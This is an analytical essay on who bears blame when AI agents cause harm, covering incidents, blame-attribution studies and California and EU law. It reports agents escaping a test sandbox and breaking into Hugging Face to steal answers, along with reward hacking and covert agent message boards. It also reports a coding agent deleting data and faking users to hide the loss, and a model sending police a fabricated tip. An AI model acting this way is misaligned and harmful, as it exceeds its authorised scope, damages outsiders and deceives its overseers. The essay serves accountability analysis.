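Before the reset, Shapira knew more about the situation than any other human. She knew that Ash belonged to Wendler, and Ash had told her that the reset would delete all the emails. She could have picked a milder option, refused at either confirmation, or asked Wendler, who worked in the same lab. In Wired's *OpenClaw Agents Can Be Guilt-Tripped Into Self-Sabotage* (2026), she recalls urging the agent to find an alternative and being amazed at the result: "I wasn't expecting that things would break so fast." Her surprise is a weak excuse because she had confirmed the step twice. She has a better one in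 Wendler's invitation to try out the agents, which was part of an experiment meant to find out how they fail.

Ash plainly failed in its judgment, because it had the information and the means to do better. It had a designated owner, had found gentler options, and could reach Wendler on Discord, its main channel to him. Nor was Ash simply obedient, since in the same study it refused to forge the sender's address on an email despite flattery and assurances that nobody would be hurt. It could evidently respond to some moral reasons but not, on this occasion, to Wendler's interest in keeping his email. Tony similarly could not see one person's pain as a reason not to slap them. The researchers use "responsibility" only for people and institutions, and nothing Ash did weakens the case for exempting current machines from blame.

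Wendler had the most control. He decided who could message Ash, what it could run and what its instructions said, and he knew that colleagues would be testing it. He could have added an instruction that only he could approve destructive commands. OpenClaw agents have ignored such instructions before, so having the software block those commands until he approved them, or keeping a copy of the mail setup, would have been safer. But he had put the agent on an isolated machine, and the main loss was his own. People who are careless with their own things do not usually wrong anybody. The case would be different if other people had been relying on that mailbox.

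The case against OpenClaw's developers is weaker than the researchers' list suggests. The list says the developers gave the agent unrestricted access to run commands, but elsewhere the researchers say that they, the researchers, chose this themselves, contrary to the default settings. The defaults may not have been very strict. OpenClaw's security guidance from May 2026 says that an agent runs commands without asking for approval by default, and that this is intentional for an assistant with a single trusted operator. The developers warn operators that everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use its tools. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists an agent shared by people who don't trust each other as "not supported", but Wired points out that nothing in the software prevents it.

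According to OpenClaw Report, an anonymous website, the software's maintainers made an angrier version of this defence, complaining that the lab had tested a personal assistant in conditions it was never built for. That is a fair reason to put most of the responsibility for the shared Discord server on the lab. It is a weaker defence of the standard rules, which tell the agent to "ask" but not whom to ask. Even a personal assistant with one operator reads email from strangers, and some of them will ask it to delete things. The developers could easily have written "ask your operator" instead.

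Moonshot trained the model, Kimi K2.5, but had no say in how the lab used it, because the weights are open and anyone can download and run them. Moonshot could have tested whether the model lets one person authorise damage to another person's property, and trained it not to. Nothing in the study shows whether the company did so or what it found. In discussing a different incident, in which someone used guilt to extract concessions from Ash, the researchers hypothesise that training a model to be helpful and to respond to people's distress may make it easy to exploit.

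They also did not repeat the reset conversation with another model, which would have helped to show how much Moonshot's training mattered. In another of their cases, Shapira asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on the same model and had the same owner, which suggests that training does not fully determine what an agent does.

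### If nobody had invited her

Nobody deserves much blame for what happened in the laboratory. The experiment made some work for Wendler, and Shapira did roughly what he had invited her to do. This is not a responsibility gap, because breaking a mail program in a study of how agents break does not call for blame.

Suppose instead that a bookkeeper runs the same agent, with the same permissions, and lets her clients message it. The day before a tax deadline, one client wants an embarrassing email deleted and talks the agent into a reset. The agent warns him that she will lose all her mail, and he confirms twice. He is clearly to blame, because he believed he was destroying someone else's correspondence. The agent's willingness to help doesn't excuse him, just as a naive office junior's willingness wouldn't.

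The bookkeeper would be negligent too, especially towards the other clients who miss the deadline because she can't get at their documents. She let people with their own interests give orders to an agent that could delete things, which OpenClaw's guidance warns against. She should have foreseen that a client might ask for something that would harm her or another client, even if she couldn't have foreseen a reset. She would have a better excuse if a company had sold her the agent for dealing with clients and told her that it would take orders only from her. In that case, the company should have tested how the agent responded to orders from clients.

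## OpenAI's test agents that broke into Hugging Face, 2026

Ash ran on an isolated machine, and the main damage it did was to its owner's email setup. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

Nobody had asked the agents to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them a goal and let them choose how to reach it. OpenAI was both developer and operator, and there was no separate user to share the blame.

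### A test with the answers online

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well they could attack software. In each exercise, an agent had to exploit a weakness in a particular program and retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. To see the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their usual refusals to help with hacking and left out the filters that guard its public products.

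The agents spent a lot of computing time getting online. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the exercises, broke in, and took some solutions from the database behind its live service. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account from 26 August, explains why the agents were so persistent. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some exercises may have no known solution. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. Of the exercises they discussed during the incident, 93% were among those 198.

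Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that investigated the agents' behaviour, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined the message board and about 700 took part in the break-in, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

Much of this effort did not even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the correct flag, which they had worked out from public material. But they had read that the test also checked whether a solver had used the intended weakness, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's own version of the test had no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

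### Obedient to a flawed objective

Some commentators thought the agents had simply done as they were told. Wood, in *When AI 'Goes Rogue,' Who Is Accountable?*, calls the agent "perfectly obedient, but to a flawed objective" and concludes that the error was human. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor who also denied that it had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

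They describe specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated goal but defeats the goal's purpose. OpenAI uses the related term "reward hacking" for agents that complete tasks in unintended ways to earn a higher score, or to earn it more easily. Its example is a program that played a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the course, but the program scored points by hitting targets, so it learned to hit the same ones over and over. ExploitGym was supposed to measure skill at finding weaknesses, but an agent that steals the answers demonstrates a different skill.

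The boat was obedient in a way, since it had only its score to go on and nobody had told it about the race. OpenAI's agents had much more to go on. Their task was written in words and named a target, and OpenAI had withheld internet access from them. Permissions are part of a configuration, so an agent that gets round them isn't following its configuration.

Wood could answer that this is less clear in a hacking test, because the task is to get past barriers and an agent might mistake the limits of the test environment for one of them. That might excuse the agents for leaving the environment, but hardly for attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI published extracts from the agents' written reasoning, in which one noted that the task was to "exploit target, not external HF", meaning Hugging Face. Another called the attack "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." OpenAI says the agents'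 actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

Wood and Woodward had only OpenAI's preliminary account. The later account suggests that the agents were more obedient to their training than to their task. A training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during the run. The agents may therefore have behaved much as their training disposed them to, though nobody at OpenAI had wanted that behavior. Wood is still right to look for human error, but his argument doesn't require the agents to have been obedient, because a company can also be careless with a disobedient machine.

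*‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, was talking about Anthropic when he said that some agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Anthropic's models had also got into real companies' systems during tests, and Seth's remark fits that case better than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's account in July, it told Claude in the prompt that everything around it was a simulation and that it had no internet access. Claude was in fact online, because of a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Aristotle would call this ignorance of the particulars, and the people who supplied the false information have to answer for it.

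Seth dislikes the phrase "going rogue" because it makes software sound like a person. The word "obedient" has the same fault. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) is more careful, writing that an agent may pursue its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authorised scope.

### Whether anyone has to say "without breaking into anything"

Suppose a company hires a security tester to attack its website and find a password hidden there. The tester fails, so he breaks into a supplier's office and copies the password from a notebook. He could not defend himself by saying his contract didn't mention the supplier. Agency law requires him to interpret his instructions sensibly, and any reasonable person knows that an instruction to find a password doesn't permit burglary.

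By that standard, OpenAI's instruction to the agents already included the limit. But a configuration doesn't include every sensible limit. The landlord who set the heating timetable surely did not want to put a tenant in hospital. If that wish were part of the configuration, the timetable would contain an unwritten exception for pneumonia, and the heating agent would have broken its configuration by turning off the boiler. No agent could then do serious harm by following its configuration, unless its operator wanted the harm. Operators could also answer every complaint by saying that the agent had broken an unwritten rule.

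We should separate what an instruction means from what controls the agent. By reading the instruction reasonably, we can judge whether the agent did what its operator wanted. But an unstated limit is part of the configuration only as far as training has made the agent respect it, and the operator can rely on that limit only as far as testing has shown that the agent respects it.

OpenAI's agents respected this limit unevenly. Some read about the attack on the message board and refused to join in, including one that called it "clearly unethical". Another stopped because it thought the attack was outside its task, but resumed when a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Ash made a similar mistake when it asked Natalie Shapira, instead of its owner, to approve the reset.

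After the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had a fair reason to leave out some of these safeguards, since it is hard to measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to. But an instruction not to attack anyone else's systems would probably not have distorted the measurement, and monitoring the agents would not have either.

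### A gym class, a database and a murder tip

In three smaller cases, the instructions left different amounts unsaid.

An Australian called Andrew, who works at an AI company, asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude to book him a place in a gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw that let it book months further ahead than the gym allowed, and that it removed another person from a waitlist. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says instead that the agent allegedly bumped someone from the class itself. Andrew had asked only for a place and had set no limits, but few people would think to forbid hacking when they book a gym class. He was at most slightly careless, though someone in his line of work might have known to check what the agent was doing. Once he knew what it had done, he was responsible for telling the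 gym.

An entrepreneur using a coding agent from the software company Replit set limits for it and wrote the important ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, made up four thousand users to hide the damage, and falsely told him that the data was unrecoverable (Huang 2026, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*). Nobody can defend the agent by pointing to its instructions, because it disobeyed them. The entrepreneur had foreseen the danger and set limits to prevent it, so most of the blame belongs to Replit if its testing should have shown that the agent could ignore plain limits.

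An agent can also lose an instruction. Huang mentions a Meta researcher who told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. The software's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. This is hard to call disobedience, because the model no longer had the instruction. The fault lies with whoever built or chose a memory system that can discard a safety limit without warning.

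In the third case, the agent's list of prohibitions had a gap. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the form there to send the police a tip. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October and explained that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

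The explanation is accurate but does little to excuse Anthropic. A false murder tip is arguably destructive, since detectives who believed it might have wasted weeks or questioned an innocent person. Even if the list did permit the tip, Cruise's collision software had already shown the risk of relying on a list of exceptions. Anyone who gives an agent tasks on random live websites should expect it to find forms that real people read. The police flagged the tip as spam and did not investigate, so the harm was small. They were angrier that the company took two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

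### The intent that US hacking law requires

Prosecutors would have had an easy case against a person who had broken into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The Act also covers damage caused recklessly, but only if the person accessed the computer intentionally.

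It is hard to find anyone who meets this requirement. The agents chose to break in, but they are not legal persons, so no court can convict them. A company can commit a crime, but it generally does so through the acts and intentions of its people, and nobody at OpenAI intended an intrusion. American law also treats someone who deliberately uses another to commit a crime as if they had committed it themselves, but OpenAI did not deliberately use the agents against Hugging Face. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that no court has yet ruled on intent where an AI agent made the intrusion. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to this statute as it stands.

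Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at the Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident would make it read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

The comparison is effective, but changing that word adds proof of knowledge, which is missing in the agent's case. An employee who wrote "this is arguably unauthorized" and then carried on would have shown that he knew what he was doing, and a court could attribute his knowledge to OpenAI. Nobody has established that the same words in an agent's reasoning show the knowledge the statute requires. Ohm accepts that criminal laws that depend on human intent are hard to apply to autonomous systems. He wants Congress to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

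Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, sees a risk that an agent will do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Members of Congress have proposed several bills to make developers liable.

Weil is right about the hacking statute, but a negligence claim needs no intent to break in. Ohm told the senators that state negligence and product liability claims may already be available. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which he thinks is harder while the industry is still working out what reasonable practice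 is. But plaintiffs may not need to explain the model's inner workings. Anat Lior of Drexel University points out that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

Negligence law would leave part of the gap that worries Weil, because a developer that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and Hugging Face's losses may have been mostly the cost of investigating and cleaning up.

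On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's computers, and is not asking for damages. Liu reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The lack of intent matters less for blame. It means that nobody should say OpenAI hacked Hugging Face on purpose, but it does not clear the company of carelessness.

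### What OpenAI could have foreseen

OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", which was true of its details. The company had tested the isolated environment, and the agents got out through previously unknown weaknesses. Nobody could have predicted that they would end up inside Hugging Face in particular.

However, the company presumably isolated the agents because it knew that an agent told to attack software might attack the wrong software. There had been public warnings too. In February, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had taken risky actions without permission when pursuing narrow goals in tests, including sending unauthorised emails, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In April, another Claude model got out of a restricted test environment, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes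 test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes. Researchers had told that model to try, so its escape didn't show whether a model would do this uninvited.

OpenAI had more specific warnings of its own. In late May, a team inside the company saw an agent using a message board and getting online without permission. In early July, the agents' heavy activity brought down an internal service. The security team fixed what it had found, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or how significant it was.

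This may excuse those leaders, but it doesn't excuse the company, which is responsible for getting warnings from the people who notice a problem to the people who can stop a test. Uber's trainers and engineers had similarly failed to communicate about jaywalkers. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The July version might have done worse, but it would have been better than no monitoring.

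OpenAI was therefore probably negligent. The company would have been reckless if anyone with the power to stop the tests had understood the reports from May and let the tests continue, but nothing it has published suggests that this happened.

Since 21 July, companies have had a much weaker excuse for being surprised by what their agents do. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first organisation could say it did not know its agents might act like this. Kajunju thinks that by the third or fourth incident, a company is acting knowingly. That goes a little too far, because knowledge under the Model Penal Code requires practical certainty, and most tests do not end in a break-in. A company that runs the same risk again without new precautions is better described as reckless. Even recklessness may not be enough under the hacking statute, because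 being aware that an agent might break in somewhere is different from intending it to.

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed its own. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compares the two cases. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and turned off the model providers' filters for hacking. One agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute noticed after three days and contained the problem within about an hour of the alert. It had little time to redesign its test after OpenAI's mistake, but enough to pause it. The institute had less excuse than most for carrying on, because its job is to look for this kind of behaviour.

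Anthropic sensibly responded to OpenAI's disclosure by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations, in one case as early as April, and that none of the three had noticed. But Anthropic didn't report the false murder tip from July until the autumn.

Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the incidents as one problem, because OpenAI's isolation failed, Anthropic had misconfigured a test, and the British institute had deliberately allowed internet access. That is good advice for repairs, but it doesn't excuse the next laboratory if its agents get out by yet another route. To be at fault, the laboratory need only have foreseen that an agent under test might act against outsiders, and there are now several public examples of that. There are also known precautions. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all tests where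 models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

By contrast, most people who ask an agent to book a gym class have never read an incident report and cannot rerun the agent to see what it might do. The companies that sell these agents have read the reports and can build in limits that their customers would not think to mention.

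## An experiment on whom people blame

After the break-in at Hugging Face, some commentators blamed OpenAI and others said that its agents had gone rogue. Jurors may have to make the same choice, most of them without having read any philosophy on the subject. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how ordinary people judge a similar crime.

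The experiment consisted of five online studies based on one invented story. A widely used AI system breaks into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars, and a user called Henry Brown has some part in it. The studies recruited participants from the UK and the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party. Each party had its own scale, so participants could blame the AI more without blaming Brown less.

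### Who chose the crime

In Study 1, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and that the AI had decided by itself to hack bank accounts. Mean blame was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown. Participants also rated the AI as more of a cause (80.4 against 42.2) and better able to foresee the losses (67.9 against 38.1). Of the explanations they gave for their ratings, 26% referred to intent or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to a broken norm.

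Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people for Study 2 and gave each one of three versions of a scenario. In the first, Brown told the AI to make money "by infiltrating accounts at Zonda National Bank", so he specified both the goal and the means. Mean blame was 86.7 for Brown and 47.4 for the AI. In the second, Brown asked only for money and the AI chose the means. Mean blame was 49.7 for Brown and 73.7 for the AI. In the third, Brown told the AI only that he hoped to fund a political campaign, and the AI decided to seek money and influence. The scores were nearly the same as in the second version, at 49.4 for Brown and 73.2 for the AI.

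It is odd that Brown averaged 49.4 for talking about his ambitions. Some participants probably blamed him a great deal and others hardly at all, because the standard deviation was 35 points, more than if people had picked numbers at random.

Brown's request was part of the AI's configuration. An order to hack a particular bank specifies the act, like the landlord's timetable, while a request for money leaves the means open, like a limit on the gas bill. Participants put most of the blame on Brown when he had specified the act and on the AI when he had not. Their judgment of Brown, at least, seems right.

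But the story changed Brown's intentions along with his instruction. When he named the means, he was a criminal, described as "a malicious user". Unlike the landlord, Brown never names the means without intending harm, so Study 2 cannot separate the effect of a precise instruction from the effect of a malicious one.

### Obedience excuses a machine more than a person

For Study 3, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles and recruited 160 new participants. The AI told Brown either to make money by hacking the bank or simply to make money, and Brown did the hacking. Together with Study 2, these results give a human and an AI score for each role, rounded here to whole numbers.

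| What the agent did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on someone's order | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank when asked for money | 94 | 74 |

The human got more blame than the AI in every role. The difference was largest, at 40 points, when they carried out an order. An AI that hacked the bank on Brown's order got 26 points less blame than one that chose to, but for a human the reduction was only 7 points. The scale's limit of 100 may explain part of this, because it left the human's score little room to rise. Even so, participants seem to have accepted obedience as a partial excuse for a machine but as almost no excuse for a person. The judge at Lieutenant Calley's court-martial drew a similar contrast between soldiers and machines.

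Carro and Lagnado attribute the difference to autonomy. A person can refuse a criminal order, whereas people may think of an AI as a tool under the control of whoever instructs it. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much control participants thought each party had. The table also compares separate groups of participants. Those in Study 3 were about seven years older on average, and they read a more unusual story, in which the AI wanted money for its own political campaign.

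### Adding a developer

Study 4 added the company that had developed the AI. Half of the 160 participants read that Brown had ordered the hacking. In this version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. The other half read that Brown had asked only for money and then gone grocery shopping, leaving the AI unsupervised. In that version, the developer had done too little security testing, and experts said that more could have revealed the problem.

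When Brown ordered the crime, he got 87.5 for blame, the developer 77.8 and the AI 49.2. When he asked only for money, the developer got 82.2, the AI 68.5 and Brown 36.4.

People did not blame a developer that had found the danger and carried on significantly more than one that had not looked for it, although they thought the former was better able to foresee the outcome (80.8 against 61.7). The Model Penal Code would treat the first developer's conscious disregard of the risk as worse. Participants may have disagreed with the Code, but the malicious Brown may also have drawn some blame away from the developer that ignored its own tests.

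Brown's low score is more surprising. He had left the AI alone although the developer expected users to watch it, yet his score was about 13 points lower than in Study 2, where nobody mentioned supervision or a developer. The AI's score barely changed. The developer's carelessness seems to have made people more lenient towards Brown but not towards the AI. It does not excuse Brown's own carelessness, but his lapse was minor, and few people would expect an AI to rob a bank while they were out buying groceries.

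Foreseeability is hard to interpret in these studies because Carro and Lagnado measured it but did not vary it directly. In Study 2, the AI did the same hacking whether or not Brown had ordered it. Participants still rated the AI as better able to foresee the losses when it had chosen the crime itself (68.9 against 51.9). They may have decided first that the AI was to blame and then credited it with more foresight.

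### Splitting the agent in two

In Study 5, the story divided the AI into a language model, which planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. Another 160 people took part. When Brown ordered the hacking, his blame rating was 92.9, compared with 48.1 for the model and 49.7 for the tool. When he asked only for money, his rating was 28.2, compared with 69.9 for the model and 79.3 for the tool.

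The tool's slightly higher score is puzzling, since the model had turned a harmless request into a plan to rob a bank. Carro and Lagnado point out that people often assign more responsibility to whoever acts last. An engineer, though, would probably look at the model first. In the case of Ash, the laboratory agent that wiped its owner's email setup, following the participants' instinct would mean scrutinizing OpenClaw, whose software ran the commands, more than Moonshot, whose model generated them.

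Brown received over 21 points less blame than in the matching version of Study 2, although he had done the same thing. Describing the machinery in more detail may have made him seem less important. If this holds up, a careless operator's lawyer could help the client just by explaining to the jury how agents work.

### Why other studies disagree

Studies of whether people blame machines more than humans have had mixed results. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the human in the story did the same thing as the machine. In this experiment, people blamed the human, Brown, less than the AI when Brown asked for money and the AI chose to steal it, but more than the AI when Brown also chose to steal.

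In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 Americans that "Jarvis" managed a company's potato fields and used a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. The act was the same in every version, but Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions a dry season left many people ill, and in others rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

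Participants thought the act was about equally wrong whoever did it, and they blamed the company about as much as the employee. They blamed the robot somewhat less, which fits the role swap. But knowledge affected their judgments much more than the kind of agent did.

Stuart and Kneer also found that people blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when it did no harm. They suggest that people sense a danger that blaming the robot would let the responsible humans escape blame. But they did not ask participants to rate those humans. The effect was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not quite significant when it did not.

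Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such leniency towards machines. Participants blamed whoever had violated a norm, human or machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Meier and colleagues think people hold machines they see as autonomous to human standards. Carro and Lagnado's results are partly consistent with this, since the gap between human and AI halved when the AI chose the crime itself.

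The way researchers ask the question matters too. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) asked 180 people to divide 100 points of responsibility for incidents such as a photo program labelling Black people as gorillas. On average, the AI got about 8 points, the programmers 40, the company 35 and the government 17. With a fixed total, giving one party more points leaves fewer for the others. That cannot explain the whole difference from Carro and Lagnado, because converting their scores for Brown, the AI and the negligent developer into shares of 100 still gives the AI about 37. In their story, the AI also "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", which probably encourages people to blame it.

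Joo then tested whether an AI that seems to have a mind attracts more blame. In one experiment, some participants read about an AI called Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. Tony got 10.2 out of 100 points of blame, against 5.8 for an AI without a name or hobbies, and the company's share fell from 29.5 to 23.2. This experiment had only 101 participants, and its results were barely significant on a one-sided test. In another experiment, where participants rated each party separately, a humanlike AI got more blame but the company did not get less. So there is only weak evidence that companies can escape blame by giving their software a personality.

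In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide legal fault for accidents involving AI. Of those included in this analysis, 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself. Jurors who thought AI systems could plan or feel were barely more likely to do so. But these jurors rated the minds of AI systems they use every day, whereas Joo changed the description of the AI in the story.

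For cars, Nguyen and colleagues cite one experiment in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones, and another in which they blamed the automated driver less when a human shared the driving and both made mistakes. A human who can take over is easy to blame, as Rafaela Vasquez was after Uber's crash. Ownership may matter as well. *The Double Standard of Ownership* reports three experiments in which people never blamed property that could act for itself more than they blamed its owner, though it cautions that asking about both at once may have led people to compare them. Brown was an ordinary user of someone else's AI, so an operator who owns and configures an agent might get more blame than he did.

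In healthcare, a professional often makes the final decision. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites surveys in which the public mostly held physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often pointed to developers and institutions. An AI therapist replaces the professional instead of advising one. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado compared how 298 participants judged AI and human therapists. Carro and Lagnado report that participants blamed the two to a fairly similar degree.

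### What popular blame can and cannot settle

Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. But the philosophical argument is about whether anyone deserves blame, so results about whom people blame cannot refute it. In Study 4, the careless developer plainly deserved blame.

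*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes an experiment on military harm in the US, Japan and Germany. Participants held AI systems morally responsible, and blamed a human-robot team about as much as a team of two humans. This supports John Danaher's prediction that people will want someone punished even when there is no proper target.

Popular judgments still matter in practice, because juries decide many claims for damages. Nguyen and colleagues told their mock jurors that software cannot bear legal fault and had them divide the fault again. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, the user or the victim ended up with a larger share. Much of this increase is arithmetic, since removing one party leaves more for the others. Even allowing for that, some blame shifted from the company that deployed the AI to the user or victim in 27% of the judgments. A victim who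 is assigned part of the AI's share may get less compensation.

The findings may not hold everywhere. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment in which the way an author had produced a harmful blog post affected blame in the UK and China but not clearly in the US or Singapore. Carro and Lagnado tested only British and American internet users, who were paid less than a pound to read a short story, and people who have lost their savings might judge differently.

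### The missing experiment

The more serious limitation for cases like the heating agent's is that Carro and Lagnado's AI deliberately commits a crime rather than overlooking something. Anyone can see that robbing a bank is wrong without knowing details such as a tenant's pneumonia.

One of Nguyen and colleagues' stories comes closer. A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, without mentioning that a neighbour's shop keeps its data on the same server. The AI finds the server full, assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. Most of the data belonged to the neighbour, who loses $100,000. Jurors gave the AI some fault in 37% of the judgments on this story. One juror, who gave it 65% of the fault, objected that it had acted "without checking with anyone first".

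This AI showed poor judgment, but every juror for this story read the same version, so the results don't show how much the unasked question mattered. The neighbour had also ignored two emails recommending backups. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* describes an experiment with a related limitation. It concerned a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information. The researchers varied the AI's role and the human's authority, but not what the AI knew. They say that testing the effect of telling participants the AI lacked crucial information would need a new experiment.

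Someone could run that experiment with the heating case. Every participant would read that the landlord set the timetable to save gas, that the agent followed it exactly and that a tenant ended up in hospital with hypothermia. The tenant's message would vary between versions: she sends nothing, writes that her flat is chilly, or writes that she has pneumonia and is in bed. Half the participants would read about an AI agent and half about a human caretaker, either of whom could have left the boiler on or texted the landlord.

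If people think that following instructions excuses an agent, its blame should stay about the same whatever the tenant writes. If they expect the agent to act on what the tenant tells it, its blame should rise as her message becomes clearer. The landlord does the same thing in every version, so if the landlord's blame falls as the agent's rises, people are letting the agent's lapse excuse the person who configured it.

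The researchers could then add a complaint from the previous winter to half the stories, to vary what the landlord could foresee instead of only asking about it. They should have some participants rate each party separately and others divide 100 points among the parties, since Joo's results depended on the format. Without these additions, the design has six versions and would need fewer than five hundred people, with fifty to eighty readers for each version, as in most of Carro and Lagnado's studies.

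## Two laws: California's ban on blaming the machine and Europe's product liability directive

Some mock jurors assign part of the legal fault for an accident to the AI itself, which has no money and cannot be sued. This could help defendants, but since 1 January 2026, defendants in California can no longer argue that the AI acted on its own. The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Under a directive that applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a developer may have to pay for an injury even if nobody at the company was careless.

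### The argument that California ruled out

Assembly Bill 316 added a single section to California's Civil Code, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces. Under this section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The heating agent fits this definition, so the ban would bind both the firm that developed it and the landlord who used it. A plain timer probably falls outside the definition because it infers nothing.

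Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman who wrote the bill, had worse cases in mind. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she refers to AI that had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

Defendants keep all their other defences and may offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they may also offer evidence about the comparative fault of other people or entities. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified what defendants could still present (California Legislature, 2025).

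The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". AB 316 is narrow because it does not make anyone liable. A tenant who could not have proved carelessness before the law took effect still cannot win.

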